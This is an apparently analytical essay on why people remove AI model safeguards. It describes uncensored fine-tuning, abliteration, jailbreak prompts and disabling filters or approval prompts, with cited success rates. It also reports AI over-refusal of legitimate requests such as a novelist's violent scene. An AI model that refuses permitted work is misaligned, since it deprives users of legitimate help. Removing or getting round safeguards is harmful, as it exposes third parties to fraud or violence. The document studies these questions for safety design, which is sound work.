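# Why users remove the safeguards of AI models, and what this reveals

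## The safeguards in AI models and the ways users remove them

AI chatbots run on language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue and answer text. Developers add safeguards to these products. A safeguard, or safety layer, is any part of an AI product meant to prevent harmful output or action. Some users remove safeguards by retraining models so that they no longer refuse requests, sharing prompts that get round restrictions, leaving out safety instructions, or switching off checks that interrupt their work. Their reasons matter for design because a safeguard that people remove for being slow needs a different fix from one they remove because it blocks a fraud.

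Which safeguards a user can remove depends largely on where the model runs. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on their developers' servers, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it.

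### Four kinds of safeguard

A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, and it is stored in the model's weights. The developer decides which requests the model is trained to decline, and users of a closed model cannot switch the refusals off. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that models refuse innocuous ones.

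The second error is usually called over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is legitimate under the developer's own rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) considers a person who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should refuse if the person wants to know how much explosive to buy. But if the person gives no sign of wanting to build anything, the question is school geometry, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. The company also admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the document. Partial compliance is a middle course in which the model gives general information but withholds actionable detail. For example, when a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit for a terrorist group, OpenAI wants the model to decline and offer an outline of how such pamphlets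 work.

A system prompt consists of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, often including safety rules. It is ordinary text and does not change the model's weights. OpenAI can insert its own instructions into a conversation, and a business that builds an app on OpenAI's model can add others to the same conversation, which rank below OpenAI's and above the user's requests. A revision of the Spec in October 2026 kept this division of control. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new document "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know these messages exist, so a person who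 meets a refusal may be unable to tell whether it came from the model's training, OpenAI's instructions or the app's.

An external filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Often it is a smaller model trained to classify text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used such a classifier to grade answers as safe or unsafe in their experiments, and a company can put the same kind of program between its model and the public. Whoever runs the service controls the filter. OpenAI justifies precautions outside the model, such as blocking particular requests and watching for unusual activity, on the grounds that the model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. The filter adds processing to each request it checks, and a false alarm blocks an answer that the model would have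 given.

An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an AI agent's action before the agent carries it out. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running programs or sending email. The prompt is part of the product around the model, and the product's designer decides when it appears and may let the user change that. It guards against mistakes as much as misuse. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Prompts require attention and cause delays, which add up over a long job such as a coding agent's. Approval also does not guarantee that an action succeeds. In release notes on purchases by agents, OpenAI warns that approval alone does not confirm an order and tells users to check with the merchant.

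### How users remove them

Uncensored fine-tuning uses further training to undo a model's trained refusals. Someone trains an open-weight model on examples of compliance until its tendency to refuse fades. This requires suitable data and some experience with training models, but little money. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the protections from a large model for under $200.

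Abliteration also removes safeguards, but without retraining the model. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single internal signal. When they edited the weights to suppress it, the models rarely refused and otherwise worked much as before. When they strengthened the signal instead, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

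At first, the edit required working knowledge of a model's internals. In late 2025, a tool appeared that automated the process, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The head of one AI security company told NPR that a job for a senior data scientist had become something anyone with a cheap laptop could do.

Both methods yield an uncensored model, an open-weight model altered so that it seldom or never refuses. The change is permanent in that copy and in any copies made from it. The original developer cannot detect the alteration, see what people then ask the model, or reverse the change, though the user can go back to the original version. "Uncensored" is still a matter of degree. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

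A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safeguards would block. It leaves the model unchanged. Typically the user disguises the request or presents it as part of a role-play, and the effect is limited to that conversation. On a hosted service, the developer may find the prompt in its records and train the model against it or add it to a filter. Inventing a jailbreak takes skill, as Sokhansanj notes, but copying one that someone else has posted takes hardly any.

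Researchers use the word "jailbreak" differently. Arditi and colleagues apply it to their own weight edit, while Sokhansanj keeps it for prompts. The narrower usage seems better because the two acts have such different consequences. A developer that patches a prompt jailbreak protects its whole service at once, but the patch has no effect on an altered model on someone's laptop.

The simplest way to remove a safeguard is to leave it out or turn it off. People who run an open-weight model decide whether to give it a system prompt or a filter, and users of an agent can sometimes turn off approval prompts. This takes little skill and is just as easy to undo. Developers can notice the change only if the product still runs through their servers.

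Leaving out the system prompt affects some models much more than others. Arditi and colleagues tested an abliterated version of a small Llama 2 chat model, which Meta released in 2023. It produced harmful output for 22.6% of test requests with its standard system prompt and 79.9% without it. An abliterated model of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen family did so for 79.2% with its prompt and 74.8% without it. The Llama prompt contained explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen prompt was minimal, but further analysis suggested that the wording alone did not explain the difference between the models.

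Users can loosen some safeguards without breaking any rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which developers and users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a user who asks the chatbot to insult him as a joke overrides a default against abuse, and OpenAI wants the model to comply.

### The people involved

The term "user" covers several groups. Chatbot users control little more than the prompt, so they can jailbreak a closed model but not alter it. Developers who build applications on someone else's model also write the system prompt and choose which model to use and which filters to add. Producers make uncensored models, and redistributors repackage them, usually in compressed form, so that others can easily run them on ordinary computers. People who only download these models have not removed any safeguards themselves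 and may never have encountered a refusal.

10a Labs found that only 24% of producers also redistribute, so the two groups are mostly different people and may have different motives. One of the three largest redistributors had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 6% of them were uncensored. This suggests that the redistributor was motivated more by an interest in converting models than by a view about safeguards.

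Redistribution also makes the removal of safeguards last, because copies spread across accounts, file formats and sites and remain available after a platform takes down the original. Platforms do not always take down the originals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in October 2026 the model-sharing site withdrew one model marketed for cyberattacks while others with similar labels stayed up.

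People can use an uncensored model without downloading it. 10a Labs found that programmers had connected such models to bots on a messaging service, where non-technical people can chat with them. Companies also sell access. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large commercial marketplace and called hosted versions rare, but that description is now out of date. By September 2026 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) had reported on a start-up that offered models with the refusals removed, apparently for developers annoyed by over-cautious safeguards. These models still do not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. A company that hosts a model can also monitor its customers' requests, which nobody can do for a model on a private computer.

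### One violent scene, layer by layer

In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content, in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). Its October 2025 rules barred extreme gore except in artistic, historical and similar contexts where it is appropriate. Those rules should allow a novelist to ask a chatbot for a bloody murder scene, but the request can still fail.

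When a novelist asks for a murder scene, the model may refuse because the request resembles others it was trained to decline, or it may write the scene without the violence. The novelist will probably rephrase the request and explain that the scene is for a thriller. That explanation is legitimate context if it is true, but someone who isn't writing a novel can use the same words as a jailbreak, and the model has little evidence to distinguish the two.

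The novelist may be using a writing app made for schools, whose system prompt rules out graphic violence. Explaining the request will not help, because the app developer's instruction outranks the user's, and the novelist may not know that the instruction exists. The novelist will probably try another app. OpenAI relies on this kind of switching when it gives developers broad latitude, because it believes that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive.

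In a third case, the model writes the scene but an external filter blocks the output. Giving the model more context doesn't help, since it has already complied. Different wording might get past the filter, and so might asking for the scene in milder pieces.

The novelist would see an approval prompt if an agent working on the manuscript was about to overwrite the old chapter, but not in a chat window. The prompt concerns the file, not the murder. After enough of these interruptions, the novelist may start approving the prompts without reading them, or turn them off.

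The other option is to download an uncensored model. This avoids the refusal, but it also removes the app's system prompt and the company's filter, whether or not either was causing a problem. A writer who objected to one mistaken refusal now has a model that would probably also help plan a real murder.

### Candidate motives

The novelist's motive is an over-refusal. It is one of several that might lead a person to remove a safeguard, and they can overlap:

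- The model refuses legitimate requests, and the user wants them answered.
- Filters and approval prompts cause delay.
- Safeguards cost money to run, or a free model on one's own computer replaces a paid service.
- The user objects on principle to companies deciding what a model may say. The developer of a removal tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" makes these decisions for everyone.
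- The user is curious about what the model will do without its restrictions.
- The user wants sexual content. Several accounts on the social network X told of generating pornography with abliterated models, NPR found.
- The user's profession calls for it, as in security research, or in police work that simulates a terrorist attack.
- The restriction is political. A vendor quoted in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* said that financial firms hesitate to use models built on Chinese ones, partly for fear that inherited censorship would skew the output on matters such as Chinese property risk.
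- The user intends a crime. On a cybercrime forum, one member wanted to get round a model's safeguards in order to make scam calls.

Users' stated motives for removing safeguards are the reasons they give, while their revealed motives are the reasons their behaviour suggests. The two can differ because some motives are embarrassing or illegal, so a person who wants pornography or help with a fraud may cite research or free speech instead. People can also give the wrong reason sincerely. Someone who removed a safeguard out of irritation may later come across an argument about corporate censorship and come to believe that was the reason. Toolmakers and enthusiasts are also overrepresented among the people who explain themselves in public.

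Users' behaviour is also hard to interpret. NPR relied mostly on anecdotes because nobody monitors models that run on private computers. Download counts are public, but Sokhansanj cautions that they measure distribution rather than the number of users, since one person may download the same model again for each new machine. The counts also do not distinguish novelists from fraudsters, or either group from people who wanted a free, private model and did not care whether it refused requests. It is similarly hard to infer the intent of the people who produce these models. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that a person who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for either purpose.

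## Theories of why people bypass safeguards, drawn from other technologies

Motives are easier to study in a factory than on a private computer. An inspector can see that a machine's guard is disabled and ask the operator why. Researchers have studied such cases in factories and offices for decades, and have mostly found that people bypass safeguards that interfere with their work. Their findings support a simple rule for when a user will remove an AI safeguard, although the rule misses some motives.

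### Machine guards

The most detailed study comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examines metalworking firms, where safety doors and covers keep people away from moving tools. In its general survey, 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were disabled permanently or some of the time. Safety specialists employed by the firms put the figure at just under a third. Later publications, such as KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), present the 37% as a finding, although it was the respondents' estimate and not a count of disabled devices.

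For the other survey, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire, together with the operator if possible, whenever they found a tampered machine on a routine visit. They collected data on 202 machines. The survey can't show how common tampering is, and it probably over-represents tampering that is easy to see, but it links the reasons for tampering to particular machines.

About a quarter of the operators said bypassing the guard made the work faster or more productive, and a similar share said it let them see what the machine was doing. In over 9% of cases, the job required bypassing the guard. Nearly a third regarded the guard as harassment and said the machine didn't need one. Only 3% saw tampering as a sporting challenge, though operators may be reluctant to admit this to an accident insurer.

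Many of the machines offered no safe alternative. Operators had bypassed guards on 100 machines during automatic operation, and 60 of those had no safe way to make the manual interventions that the work required. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines with guards bypassed in special modes such as set-up. (An overview chapter puts the share at 30 to 40%, perhaps because it counts against all 202 machines.)

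One example is a machining centre built in 2001, which a firm used to finish large moulds. The operator had to steer the cutter by eye to a starting point inside the workpiece and could not see well enough with the door shut. Set-up mode limited the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute, but it needed at least 5,000 to survive contact with the metal. Although the machine complied with the relevant standard, the operator could not do the job with the guard working. Apfeld and colleagues suggested adding a mode that would restrict the machine's functions but let the operator do this one step with the door open.

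Tampering was also easy. It took 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool. Operators could undo 90% of the changes quickly, yet in 69% of cases they left the guard disabled during automatic operation, even if they had bypassed it for another task. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because people who have worked many times without an accident come to think that none will happen.

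DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, ran a follow-up survey between 2020 and 2022, reported in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that guards were disabled at least temporarily on 27.2% of machines. This doesn't establish an improvement on 2006, because the new estimate covers machines in all industries, whereas the old one covered individual devices in metalworking. In wood and metal processing, the new estimate was 39.6%. Respondents most often named troubleshooting as the task that leads people to disable guards.

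In DGUV's survey, about 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards such as safety doors, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches into the danger zone. DGUV attributes this difference to light barriers being less of a hindrance. But the switches on safety doors are also easy to defeat, so the comparison doesn't show whether people disable the doors more often because they are a greater hindrance or because they are easier to disable.

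Respondents also reported more tampering where managers tolerated it, estimating that guards were disabled on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. This correlation doesn't establish that tolerance causes tampering, because managers may tolerate more of it where the machines are harder to use as designed.

Standards bodies have made it a design rule to reduce people's motivation to bypass safeguards. ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. In an amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007) noted that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation to defeat an interlock. The 2013 edition requires designers to minimise the motivation to do so, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)* by Fortress Safety, a manufacturer. It also has an annex on evaluating this motivation, according to SICK, another manufacturer.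 The current edition appeared in 2024, and a draft of it that ISO (2021) circulated has a clause on the subject, including extra measures to make defeat harder.

Apfeld and colleagues thought that making tampering harder would not be enough. They argued that as long as people have to bypass a machine's guard to run it, obstacles will only change how they bypass it. They were also cautious about special modes, since some machines already had one for watching the process with reduced protection, and operators often misused it.

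### Passwords and security advice

Office workers get round security rules for similar reasons. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month.

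Employees at both firms objected to password rules that didn't fit the way they worked, but they were not simply asking for less security. Staff at the technology company wanted to share passwords for group work, where the company insisted on individual ones, while staff at the construction firm objected to group passwords for personal information such as email. Employees at the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, took good care of their own passwords.

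Adams and Sasse also found that bypassing spreads, because having to get round one rule lowered people's regard for the organisation's security as a whole. Some came to think that all password mechanisms were pointless. If AI users react the same way, a few silly refusals could lose a developer more goodwill than the refused requests were worth.

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed that organisations should manage employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and concluded that people weigh the burdens and benefits of compliance to themselves, along with what they believe the organisation gains or loses. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this work, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one and that it accumulates across tasks. Someone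 may therefore switch off one safeguard because others have used up their patience. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea but not to measure anyone's budget. *Comply or die is dead* reports that a larger set of interviews, with 126 employees, also pointed to conflict between security and productive work.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are right to ignore most security advice. In his hypothetical example, an attack hits 1% of users each year and wastes 10 hours of each victim's time. Advice that prevented it completely would be worth following only if it took each user less than about one second a day, because everyone has to follow the advice and few people would have become victims. The benefit to users also looks small in his real cases. As far as he could determine, every warning about website certificates that users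 saw was a false alarm. US banks also reimbursed most victims of online fraud, so customers who took more care were mainly saving the bank's money.

Herley's calculation shows that following the advice often wasn't worth the effort, but not that users did this calculation themselves. Most of them could not have known the figures. His estimates of losses also depend on the precautions people were already taking. If everyone dropped these precautions, attacks might become more common and the advice more valuable.

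### A decision rule

These studies describe people comparing the trouble a safeguard causes them with the trouble of getting rid of it. For AI, the comparison can be written as a rule. A user removes a safeguard when

n(fv + t) > k + nq + r

where:

- n is the number of requests the user expects to make
- f is the share of requests that the safeguard wrongly refuses
- v is the user's loss from each wrong refusal
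- t is the delay or fee that the safeguard adds to each request
- k is the one-off cost of removing it, including the time needed to learn how
- q is the quality lost per request, for instance because the altered model is worse
- r is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of being caught times the cost of being caught.

The left side is the total burden of keeping the safeguard and the right side is the total burden of removing it, both as the user sees them. The loss v is what the user still loses after trying the obvious alternatives. If rephrasing a request takes ten seconds and works, the loss from a wrong refusal is only those ten seconds.

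In an example with invented figures, a user expects to make 1,000 requests. The model wrongly refuses 2% of them, at a loss of $5 each, and the safeguard adds a delay that costs $0.01 per request. Keeping the safeguard therefore costs 1,000 × (0.02 × $5 + $0.01) = $110. Removing it carries no penalty but makes the model slightly worse, which costs $0.05 per request, or $50 in total. If removal also takes $300 worth of time and skill, the total is $350, and the user keeps the safeguard. If someone publishes a tool that cuts the $300 to $5, the total falls to $55, and the user removes the safeguard even though it is no more annoying than before.

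Removing the safeguards saves this user 0.11 per request in refusals and delay but loses 0.05 in quality, a net gain of 0.06. At that rate, it takes 5,000 requests to make up for a removal effort of 300, but only 84 to make up for an effort of 5. When removal is easy, people with minor complaints do it as well as those with a lot to gain. Removing safeguards from open-weight models has become easier, so the people who do it now may have weaker reasons than those who did it a few years ago.

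With the same figures, a modest reduction in over-refusal might not change anyone's behaviour. If the developer halves wrong refusals to 1%, the cost of keeping the safeguard falls from 110 to 60, which is still more than 55. The rate has to fall below 0.9% before this user keeps the safeguard. Reducing over-refusal would still help other users, including those who never considered removing a safeguard.

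Averages can also mislead, because a developer could report a very low overall rate of wrong refusals while a small group had good reason to leave. A security researcher who has 20% of requests wrongly refused loses 1,010 by keeping the safeguard, so removal is worthwhile even if it means losing 300. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and sees one wrong refusal in a thousand requests loses only 15 and would keep the safeguard in either case.

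The rule gives every wrong refusal the same weight, but the research on compliance suggests that the tenth may annoy people more than the first. It also treats removal as a single decision about all future requests. That is often realistic for an altered model, since someone who downloads one to get around a particular refusal may keep using it for everything, much as the German operators left guards disabled after the task was over. It is less realistic for approval prompts if users can turn them off for one job and back on for the next.

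### Harm to other people

The rule leaves out harm to third parties, so a novelist and a fraudster with the same costs would make the same decision. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on someone other than the person making the decision, and they expect people to do too much of anything that imposes such costs.

Herley describes, for example, a spam campaign of 350 million messages that produced $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of someone's time, the recipients lost about 1,944 hours. Herley values that time at $28,188, a loss the spammer had no reason to care about.

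In the invented AI example, removal at a cost of 5 leaves the user 55 better off. Suppose it also causes 100 of expected harm to other people, perhaps because the user shares the altered model and someone else commits fraud with it. The user still removes the safeguard, although everyone is 45 worse off overall. A considerate user might count some of that harm, and so might one who fears the law. But the law affects the rule only through r, which is close to zero for a model on a private computer.

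Developers create an externality too. A company that sets a strict safeguard avoids scandals and lawsuits, but its users bear much of the burden of wrong refusals. This is closer to what Herley means by "externalities", the effort that attacks and security advice impose on users. Developers who ignore their users' lost time will make models that refuse too much, and users who ignore harm to strangers will remove too many safeguards. So neither a user's gain from removing a safeguard nor the fact that it prevents some harm is enough to decide whether to keep it.

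### Motives outside the rule

The rule doesn't fit curious users well, because for them removal is itself the reward. Someone who wants to see what an unrestricted model will do may remove the refusals, try a dozen prompts and never use the model again. The rule predicts that this person would leave the safeguard alone, because n is tiny. For people who enjoy the technical challenge, the effort of removal may even be a benefit.

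People who act on principle don't fit either, because they would object even if the model had never refused them anything. The German operators who regarded their guards as harassment may have felt something similar, though it is hard to separate principle from irritation in their case.

The rule fails most obviously for people who want to do harm, because f counts only wrong refusals. A fraudster whose every request is rightly refused has an f of zero, so the rule predicts that the fraudster won't remove the safeguard, despite perhaps having the most to gain from doing so. Adding another term can fix this. If g is the share of requests that the safeguard rightly refuses and w is the user's loss from each of those refusals, the left side becomes n(fv + gw + t). Better-targeted refusals reduce f without changing g.

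"Rightly" here means in accordance with the developer's rules, which prohibit some things that don't harm others. An adult who wants sexual fiction from a model that doesn't allow it belongs under g along with the fraudster. So does someone who asks a Chinese model about a censored political topic. A developer could satisfy these users by changing its rules, but not by applying the existing ones more accurately.

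### Predictions for each motive

With these additions, the theory predicts how three changes would affect removal if everything else stayed the same. In the last column, the developer places fewer restrictions on users who prove who they are or what they do.

| Motive | Over-refusal falls | Removal gets easier | Verified users get wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of legitimate requests | Removal falls, if the drop is large enough | Rises | Falls among people willing to verify |
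| Delay from filters and prompts | Little change | Rises | Little change unless access also removes the delay |
| Cost | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Principle | Little change | Rises somewhat | Little change, or rises if people object to verification |
| Curiosity | Little change | More people try it, mostly briefly | Little change |
| Sexual content | Little change if the rules prohibit it | Rises | Falls if access covers it, but less among people who want anonymity |
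| Professional need | Falls | Rises | Falls sharply |
| Political restrictions | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Crime | No change | Rises | Little change, though some will try to pass as verified |

The middle column is the least useful for telling motives apart. People with almost any motive would remove safeguards more often when doing so gets easier, so a surge in uncensored models after a new tool appears isn't evidence that users were frustrated with refusals or that they were criminals. The other two columns are more useful. For example, if a developer sharply cut wrong refusals and its users kept removing safeguards at the same rate, over-refusal would probably not have been their main reason.

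Such a test is difficult because the changes tend to happen together. A new model that refuses less than the old one may come out in the same month as a better removal tool. Removals could then rise overall even if many users no longer had a reason to remove safeguards. Ideally, a researcher would compare similar users, only some of whom got the less restrictive model.

### Where the analogy with machines fails

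A machine guard mostly protects the person using the machine. Operators have a reason to tolerate some inconvenience, because they could lose a hand if they disable the guard. Many AI safeguards protect someone else, such as the target of a scam, so the user has less reason to keep them. If factory workers disable guards that protect their own bodies, AI users should be at least as willing to remove safeguards that protect strangers, provided that removal is as easy.

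The difference also limits what redesign can do. Nearly all operators, like the designer, want to get the job done without injury, so a guard that doesn't slow the work removes most of the reason to tamper. But some AI users want exactly what the safeguard prevents. Refusals that never hindered legitimate work would still, rightly, hinder a fraudster.

A disabled guard affects one machine in one workshop, where a supervisor or inspector may notice it. An altered model, however, can be copied without limit, so one person's work lowers k for everyone else. Factories have only a weak equivalent in the matching parts for safety switches, which can be used to defeat them. Manufacturers privately told Apfeld and colleagues that they sold far more of these parts than of the switches.

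The analogy with other technologies fits some AI safeguards better than others. An approval prompt that stops an agent from deleting a user's files is much like a machine guard, because it protects the user from a loss the user wants to avoid. A filter that protects a company and its customers is more like a workplace password, because the employee bears the inconvenience and others bear most of the risk. Neither comparison is close for a refusal to help with a weapon, because the user may be the danger. If so, an effective refusal blocks something the user wants, which gives the user a reason to remove it.

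## What users say in surveys and interviews

Few researchers have asked people directly why they get round AI safeguards. A 2024 survey of British chatbot users included the question, and a set of interviews dates from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both are about jailbreaks. The evidence on people who run uncensored models is thinner and mostly indirect.

### A survey of British chatbot users

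For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a company that recruits paid survey participants. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and these regular users received a longer questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert analysed 906 people's answers after removing those who failed a quality check, rushed through or turned out not to use chatbots.

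Grosse and Ebert asked in steps rather than asking people directly whether they had "jailbroken" a chatbot, since someone can do that without knowing the word. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. They then asked people who said yes how they had noticed, whether they had ever tried to get the chatbot to produce what it had refused, and why. They count any such attempt as jailbreaking, whether or not it worked, so the category includes both people who politely explained the request a second time and people who pasted in a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards.

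Of the 834 people who answered the question about refusals, 351 had met a refusal and 231 had tried to get round one. That is about 28% of respondents and about two thirds of those who had met a refusal. If the sample is representative, roughly one UK adult in ten had tried it by mid-2024, not counting people who used chatbots only occasionally.

The two-thirds figure is more useful for understanding motive, because the 28% depends on how often chatbots refuse as well as on how people react. If half as many users had met a refusal and reacted the same way, the 28% would have been 14%, even though nobody was more willing to accept a refusal. The two-thirds figure is closer to a measure of how people react, and it suggests that most regular users try to get round a refusal sooner or later.

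The two-thirds figure is a share of people, not of refusals, so a person who accepted nine refusals and resisted the tenth counts as having tried. Some people probably also provoked refusals on purpose to see whether they could beat them, so their wish to jailbreak came before the refusal. It therefore doesn't follow that two thirds of the users who had never met a refusal would try if they met one.

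When Grosse and Ebert asked how people had noticed a refusal, 199 said the chatbot had shown its policy, 159 said it had kept withholding the information, and 47 said it had produced an error. Some of those errors may have been ordinary faults rather than refusals, though others might have come from an external filter. Chatbots have also changed a great deal since 2024, and newer figures are hard to compare. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 66.3% of just 95 respondents reported a refusal of a request they considered legitimate.

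### Motives in the survey

The 231 people who had tried to get round a refusal could choose more than one motive. Of these, 129 chose exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 chose fun or entertainment, and 120 chose obtaining specific information. Slightly more than half of the group chose each motive, and the differences are too small to rank the motives. The group gave 370 answers in total, so many people had mixed motives.

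Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better than "jailbreaking". That fits many of the answers, but about half of the group also wanted something specific from the chatbot.

The other half is harder for a developer to satisfy. If 120 people wanted information, nearly all of the other 111 must have been acting for fun or to explore. The decision rule fits these curious users badly. Even if a developer eliminated every mistaken refusal, these users would still have limits to test.

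The survey doesn't separate people with legitimate requests for information from people whose requests the developer meant to block. A novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster could all have chosen "to obtain desired information". Grosse and Ebert add that some of these attempts may have less to do with a chatbot's restrictions than with its poor performance or users' frustration with how it works.

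Only two people gave reasons of their own. One had been writing a book with the chatbot's help and mentioned a gory scene. The other knew that the chatbot had misinterpreted the request and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong". Both sound like over-refusal, and the first closely resembles the case of the novelist and the murder scene. Two answers are too few to show how common the problem is, but they point to a reason missing from the questionnaire, which is that the user thought the refusal was a mistake.

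Of the 520 men in the sample, 168 (32%) had tried jailbreaking, compared with 60 of the 380 women (16%). But Grosse and Ebert found no significant difference in motives between men and women, or between age groups. People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots also tried more often. None of these characteristics predicted jailbreaking in a statistical model that considered them together, so the survey gives little support to the idea of a typical jailbreaker.

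### Interviews with early jailbreakers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when jailbreaking chatbots was a new hobby. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of it and asked each to suggest others. The group included researchers, software engineers, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Few were women, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part.

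The interviews produced nearly 27 hours of video. Inie and colleagues analysed them using grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from what people say instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into categories. By the 28th interview, new interviews were adding little to these categories. One interviewee helped with the labelling, which gave the team an insider's knowledge but made the analysis less independent.

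Most of the participants jailbroke models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would wonder whether a model would do a certain thing, then spend an unplanned hour or two trying variations. Some treated it as a game with a set goal, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine or explain how to raise the dead, and one participant challenged friends and family to play. These players had no use for the recipe, but a developer who saw only their requests could easily have mistaken them for criminals.

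Many participants were also worried about harm. One wanted people to understand that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the company's systems under control and that a clever opponent could quickly break their safeguards. Another described a website that generated illustrated children's stories, which someone had manipulated into showing people with their heads cut off. He wanted developers to know about such attacks because they shouldn't build some applications until someone found a fix.

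This concern differs from the other motives for defeating a safeguard because the person wants the safeguard to become stronger, and would welcome a repair that a frustrated novelist might resent. It also differs from objecting to restrictions on principle, though the participants disagreed about which restrictions were worthwhile. Several doubted that offensive language, which attracted most of the publicity, was the most harmful output.

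Money and reputation mattered too. Some participants tested models for a living or studied them as researchers, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this". Others enjoyed the attention their results received on social media.

Inie and colleagues concluded that the activity was non-malicious, but their method made this conclusion likely. They recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they chose the term "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses and which they defined as non-malicious. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about illegal activity. Although the interviews are good evidence that harmless motives exist, they are very weak evidence that criminal motives are rare.

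Part of this hobby has since become a profession. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as an emerging standard practice in industry, government and universities. The paper's 22 interviewees build or reuse sets of prompts that test models for unsafe behaviour. Because their work is meant to improve safeguards, their answers provide little evidence about why ordinary users want to remove them.

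### The limits of self-report

A survey could miss criminal motives even if everyone answered honestly. Grosse and Ebert kept theirs anonymous to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but none of their answer options covered crimes such as fraud. Criminal motives could also be too rare for a survey of this size to measure and still account for much of the harm. If one jailbreaker in a hundred had a criminal purpose, a group of 231 would contain about two.

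People may be more open among sympathisers. NPR reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. The claim could be a boast, so it isn't reliable evidence of what the person did. But few people would say such a thing to a university researcher or a survey company.

The answer options also affected the survey's results. Grosse and Ebert originally offered only two motives for jailbreaking. Three volunteers who tested a draft suggested adding boundary testing, and it became the most popular answer. Without that suggestion, jailbreakers would probably have appeared to be looking for entertainment or information. Other motives, such as sexual content, objections to censorship or a mistaken refusal, might also have been popular if they had been listed. Respondents could write these under "Other", but the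 questionnaire was meant to take about five minutes, and people in a hurry tend to pick from the list.

Interviews let people describe their motives in their own words, but they can't show how common each motive is. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid numbers for this reason and use "most" to mean more than half of their 28 interviewees. They also asked participants to demonstrate an attack during the call, which let them compare what people did with what they said, though watching someone jailbreak a model doesn't reveal why they started.

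Neither study covered altered models, delay or cost, partly because of their timing. The interviews took place before Meta's first Llama model made it popular to run language models at home. When Grosse and Ebert ran their survey, only 24% of people who used chatbots at work, and 16% of those who used them in their free time, had connected one to another program such as a calendar or email. Few respondents can have had much experience with approval prompts, so the survey is not evidence that people tolerate them well.

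### People who run their own models

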